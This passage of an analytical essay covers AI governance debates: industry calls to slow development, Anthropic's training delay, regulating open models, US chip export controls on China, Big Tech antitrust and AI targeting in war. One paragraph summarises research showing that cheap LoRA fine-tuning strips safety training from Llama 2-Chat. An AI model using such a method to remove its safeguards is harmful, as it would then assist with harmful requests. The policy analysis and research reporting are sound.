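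The argument has since shifted to whether governments should forbid some systems until developers can show they are safe. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, debated this with Dean Ball in a recording published by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Tegmark argued for banning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad agreement that it is controllable and strong public support for building it. Ball replied that nobody yet knows enough about the technology or its economics to govern it well. He feared that early rules would address the wrong danger, for example rogue machines when the real problem is concentrated power, and would then be hard to remove. His worry applies to any permanent institution but has less force against a temporary halt, although a halt that ends only by consensus might not be temporary.

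In 2026 calls to slow down began to come from inside the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), they asked the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing development, and many people saw a security breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, as the trigger. The signatories requested the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt, so the letter addresses the gap Altman had pointed out in 2023. In August, according to the title of Mehta's episode of *The AI Policy Podcast*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful answers. By September, Here & Now's *Debate over AI rages from Washington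 to Silicon Valley* (2026) was reporting that leaders of powerful AI companies wanted slower development.

Even Darrell West, who in 2022 had said the danger of runaway machines was 500 years away, discussed current safety proposals that month with Tom Wheeler and Bill Galston on the Brookings podcast *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*.

In the clearest case of a company delaying its own work, Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for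 capabilities research.

A six-week training delay at one company is much less than the 2023 letter asked for, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The limit on releases is more interesting as a model for policy, because it ends when the filters are good enough rather than on a set date. But Anthropic decides when they are good enough, and it can change its mind.

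A government could do more. The SAFE AI Act would let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though Transformer notes that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The US government may already have blocked one of Anthropic's models. Shapira wrote about the ban in June 2026, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*. He thought the reason foolish but welcomed the proof that officials can halt an AI system. This is a campaigner's account, and even if it is accurate, blocking one company's product is far easier than verifying that every laboratory in several countries has stopped training.

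### Limits on open models

A regulator can take away a licence or order a recall only while the developer controls the model. Once a company publishes the trained parameters, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. Neither Altman's plan nor Marcus's therefore works fully without a decision about open models.

Hawley and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who had led the hearing, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg within weeks, in June 2023, about Meta's model LLaMA. Meta had offered the model to approved researchers, but it soon leaked onto the internet. The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risk of misuse. Meta published the next version openly that July.

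Those who want limits point out that users can remove an open model's safeguards. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) shows that a little further training on harmful requests and compliant answers is enough. The training cost less than $200 on a single graphics processor, and afterwards the model rarely refused such requests. A company that discovers the same weakness in a closed model can correct it for every user at once.

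Defenders of open models reply that closed ones leave a few companies in control of the technology, and that outside researchers need the parameters to study how models fail. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that a fair test must measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and closed models. They found that most existing studies had not measured it. The standard is sound for judging a model already on the internet, but less helpful to a regulator deciding about the next release, because nobody can withdraw the parameters by the time the extra danger has been measured.

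Biden's order postponed the choice by asking officials to study it. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency reported that the evidence did not justify restricting open models and recommended monitoring them. The Trump administration went further in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and encouraged developers to publish open models.

As a compromise, the EU excuses open models from some documentation but makes the largest ones follow the same safety rules as closed models. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model from July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of the American one. In 2025, the EU offered companies a voluntary code for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

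A capable model can fall below both thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model published in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, it performed close to the best closed models of the time. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and apply the stricter rules to its developer, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

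## Chip export controls and other measures in later debates

Governments cannot recall a published AI model, but they can restrict the hardware developers need to train the next one. The United States has tried to limit China's AI development this way since 2022, through export controls on chips. On 14 May 2025, Donvan moderated the debate "Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?" at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore.

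Lindsay Gorman, of the German Marshall Fund's technology programme, and Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer who had sat on OpenAI's board, said yes. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, and Susan Thornton, a former senior diplomat for East Asia, said no. Open to Debate's original programme listed two architects of the controls on the "yes" side, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his aide Tarun Chhabra.

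### What the controls covered

*Chips, China and Choke Points* (Steinfeld, 2025) traces US controls on Chinese technology companies from 2016. The controls at first targeted individual firms such as ZTE and Huawei, but in October 2022 the Commerce Department extended them to all of China. It required an export licence, which it would normally refuse, for chips that exceeded set thresholds for computing speed and for the speed of exchanging data with other chips. The second threshold matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The department also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

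Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for AI, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. The department banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales too, as Becher (2025) explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By the time of the debate, then, Chinese companies could legally import almost none of Nvidia's chips for AI data centres.

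The day before the debate, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week, would have limited chip sales to most countries from 15 May. The controls on China stayed in place.

Chips are easier to restrict than software because they are physical objects, a developer needs thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. The US government can block sales of chips made in Taiwan because its export rules also cover foreign goods made with American technology. A trained model is a file that anyone can copy, and a rival may not need the file if it can train its own model on the original's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of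 doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect the answers.

Chip export controls still have gaps. Smugglers have moved chips through third countries, and Chinese companies could legally rent abroad the chips they could not import. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department did not act against renting until 16 November 2026. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries. The rule takes effect after 90 days, in February 2027, more than four years after the first controls.

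### Whether the controls slow China

*US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership* (Mitchell, 2025) is the fullest written account of the debate. Gorman argued that training advanced models takes enormous computing power and that the US and its allies control a "strategic choke point" in supplying it. She argued that withholding chips would therefore slow Chinese developers, and she expected the effect to compound and give the US a head start.

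Her evidence was a remark by the head of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. He had said that money was never his company's problem but that bans on advanced chips were, and that Chinese developers had to use twice the power to get the same results. His comment about the bans supports her directly. The figure of twice the power, however, comes from a 2024 interview in which he was comparing Chinese and foreign training methods. It does not measure the effect of the controls, although a developer with less efficient methods does need more chips.

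Hurd argued that a head start would matter because whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a great advantage. He described AGI as AI that humans would find hard to control, and compared AI to nuclear fission, which can supply power or kill everybody. In a passage quoted in Open to Debate's newsletter, he said that America might not get AGI right, but that he was certain the Chinese government would not. If AGI is hard to control, though, building it first is safer only if the leader uses some of the lead to be careful. WNYC's summary of the "yes" case includes this condition, describing the lead as breathing room to develop AI safely.

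Triolo replied that the controls were not working and would not lead to American dominance. He said most experts thought Chinese companies were only three months behind. Thornton added that a third of the world's top AI scientists were Chinese, so China would be a major AI power whatever Washington did.

Three months now looks too low for the American lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. But a lead of some months is hardly dominance, and there is little sign that it has compounded as Gorman expected. She could answer that China might have caught up without the controls, and that each month of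 lead is worth more when models improve faster.

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. His account is better evidence for Gorman's first claim, that the shortage hurts, than the size of the gap is, because the gap may also reflect American companies' far higher spending.

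Triolo also complained that nobody had clearly stated the goal of the controls. Sullivan had done so in September 2022, when he said the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. But that goal has no end point, so it is hard to say what result would count as failure.

### Whether they strengthen China's chip industry

The Debrief's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI and Stop a Chip War* quotes Thornton as saying that the controls had "massively incentivized" Chinese innovation, and she pointed to DeepSeek. Triolo said they had forced Chinese companies to work together and made them more competitive at home and abroad. Gorman and Hurd answered that China could not easily replicate the chipmaking abilities of the US and its allies.

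DeepSeek is a poor example for Thornton's argument because its engineers got more out of American chips rather than replacing them. They trained the V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower data exchange that was legal to export to China until October 2023, and wrote software to work around the slow connections.

Figures for Chinese production support her better. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the Chinese market by August 2026.

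It is harder to say how much of this the American controls caused, because both governments changed their policies after the debate. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again, but Chinese officials urged companies not to buy it. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

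The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Between December 2025 and May 2026, his bureau approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is more than Huawei's planned 2026 output of the 910C, but the entries in the records are marked "Approved, not shipped".

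In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then more Chinese buyers had American approval, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, describes continued scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. According to James, the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

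Beijing's caution weakens a common argument against the controls, that selling chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead*, a written debate hosted by the think tank CSIS, Girishankar and Borman defend the controls as a national security tool. Their opponents call them a self-inflicted wound that deprives Washington of its leverage. Yet when Washington offered better chips, Beijing let in very few. Thornton could reply that three years of bans had taught Beijing not to rely on American supply. That is plausible, but China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, so the bans hastened an existing policy. Chinese chipmakers' hold on their home market also shows little about the quality of their products while their government keeps out competitors.

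### What the controls cost

Thornton said the US was giving up a third of the world's technology market. China may be that large a market, but the controls cover only advanced chips and the tools for making them. China brought in about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year before the debate. When H20 sales stopped, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could not use, but its revenue that financial year still rose about 65%, to some $216 billion. This supports Gorman's reply that American companies are short of supply, not demand. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it cannot sell in China. The loss may come later if Chinese programmers get used to Huawei's software and Huawei starts to win customers abroad.

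Events since May 2025 support Thornton's warning about relations with China more strongly. In October 2025 Beijing announced wide controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics, cars and weapons. Under a truce that followed, China suspended those controls for a year and the US suspended a new rule extending its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The dispute was about more than AI chips, but it showed that China can also restrict supplies that other countries depend on.

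Triolo also said the controls had so far precluded any real US–China collaboration on AI safety, just as AGI was approaching, and both he and Thornton warned that the controls raised the risk of conflict over Taiwan. Triolo slightly overstated the lack of collaboration, since Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024, with the controls in force, that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hurd also wanted cooperation and said the two countries should be "frenemies", but he doubted that Washington could trust a government that broke rules it had accepted.

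Hurd's complaint about trade fits badly with the rest of his case. He said that Chinese companies such as TikTok operated freely in the US while American companies could not operate in China, and that if China reciprocated, there would be no need to debate chip controls. But Apple and Tesla do a lot of business in China, and Congress had passed a law in 2024 to force TikTok's sale. More importantly, if AGI in the Chinese government's hands would be as dangerous as Hurd believed, letting Google into the Chinese market would not reduce the danger.

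Thornton rejected the idea of a contest with one winner as unworkable and dangerous. Kyle Chan, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass discuss the same question in the Brookings Institution's *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026). A lead of a few months could justify most of these costs if Hurd is right about the first-mover advantage, but it would be worth much less if AI's benefits depend more on how widely a country uses it.

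### Whether allies must join

Gorman's choke point depends on allies' cooperation, since Taiwanese, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies supply much of what goes into an AI chip. Thornton objected that these countries do not see China as an enemy as Washington does. The Netherlands and Japan did restrict exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, after American pressure. But when the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

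Washington has since made its own case harder to argue. It cannot easily ask ASML to give up Chinese customers while Nvidia sells the H200 to China and the US Treasury takes a share. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres will also restrict businesses in countries that have no dispute with China. Thornton was right about the strain, but the most important allied restriction, on ASML's most advanced machines, has remained in place since 2019.

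### Big Tech and AI weapons

On 4 December 2025, Donvan moderated Open to Debate's *Tech Titans or Tyrants* (2025), a debate on whether the US government should break up the largest technology companies. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, and the antitrust campaigner Matt Stoller argued for a breakup, against Geoffrey Manne, a law and economics scholar, and Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Tech Titans or Tyrants* (2025), Huddleston argued that AI needs research budgets beyond any start-up's reach. Manne put the largest companies' research spending at $200 billion a year and called competition in AI relentless. Ramamurti claimed that investment had fallen by half in sectors where these companies operate, and credited the 1990s antitrust case against Microsoft with opening up the web. Huddleston said the same case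 had distracted Microsoft and delayed its move into mobile phones, but that supports Ramamurti's argument, because the delay left room for Apple and Google. A student asked whether a breakup would stall medical research that relies on AI and Microsoft's cloud. Huddleston feared that it would split research teams, while Ramamurti asked whether four competing companies would not innovate faster than one. The AI industry offers some evidence for each side, since OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups and now lead the field, but grew on money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

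The weapons debate of September 2025 was about how much a military should let a machine decide. According to Open to Debate's summary, one side argued for human control up to the moment of impact, citing moral reasoning, empathy and responsibility. The other argued that AI is precise and free of emotion, and so might be more humane than older weapons. Jack Shanahan, who argued for AI, had led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first working AI programme, according to Shore Fire Media's *How Should A.I. Be Used in Warfare?* (2025). Open to Debate broadcast the episode again in April 2026, during a ceasefire in the US-Israeli war with Iran, and called it prescient in the description on Metacast's *Wartime Kill Decisions* (2026). Maven, by then a Palantir system, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).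 One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The debate compared remote pilots with weapons that act alone, and left out systems like Maven, which help people choose targets. A law that required only a human decision would allow such systems, no matter how little time the human had to check.
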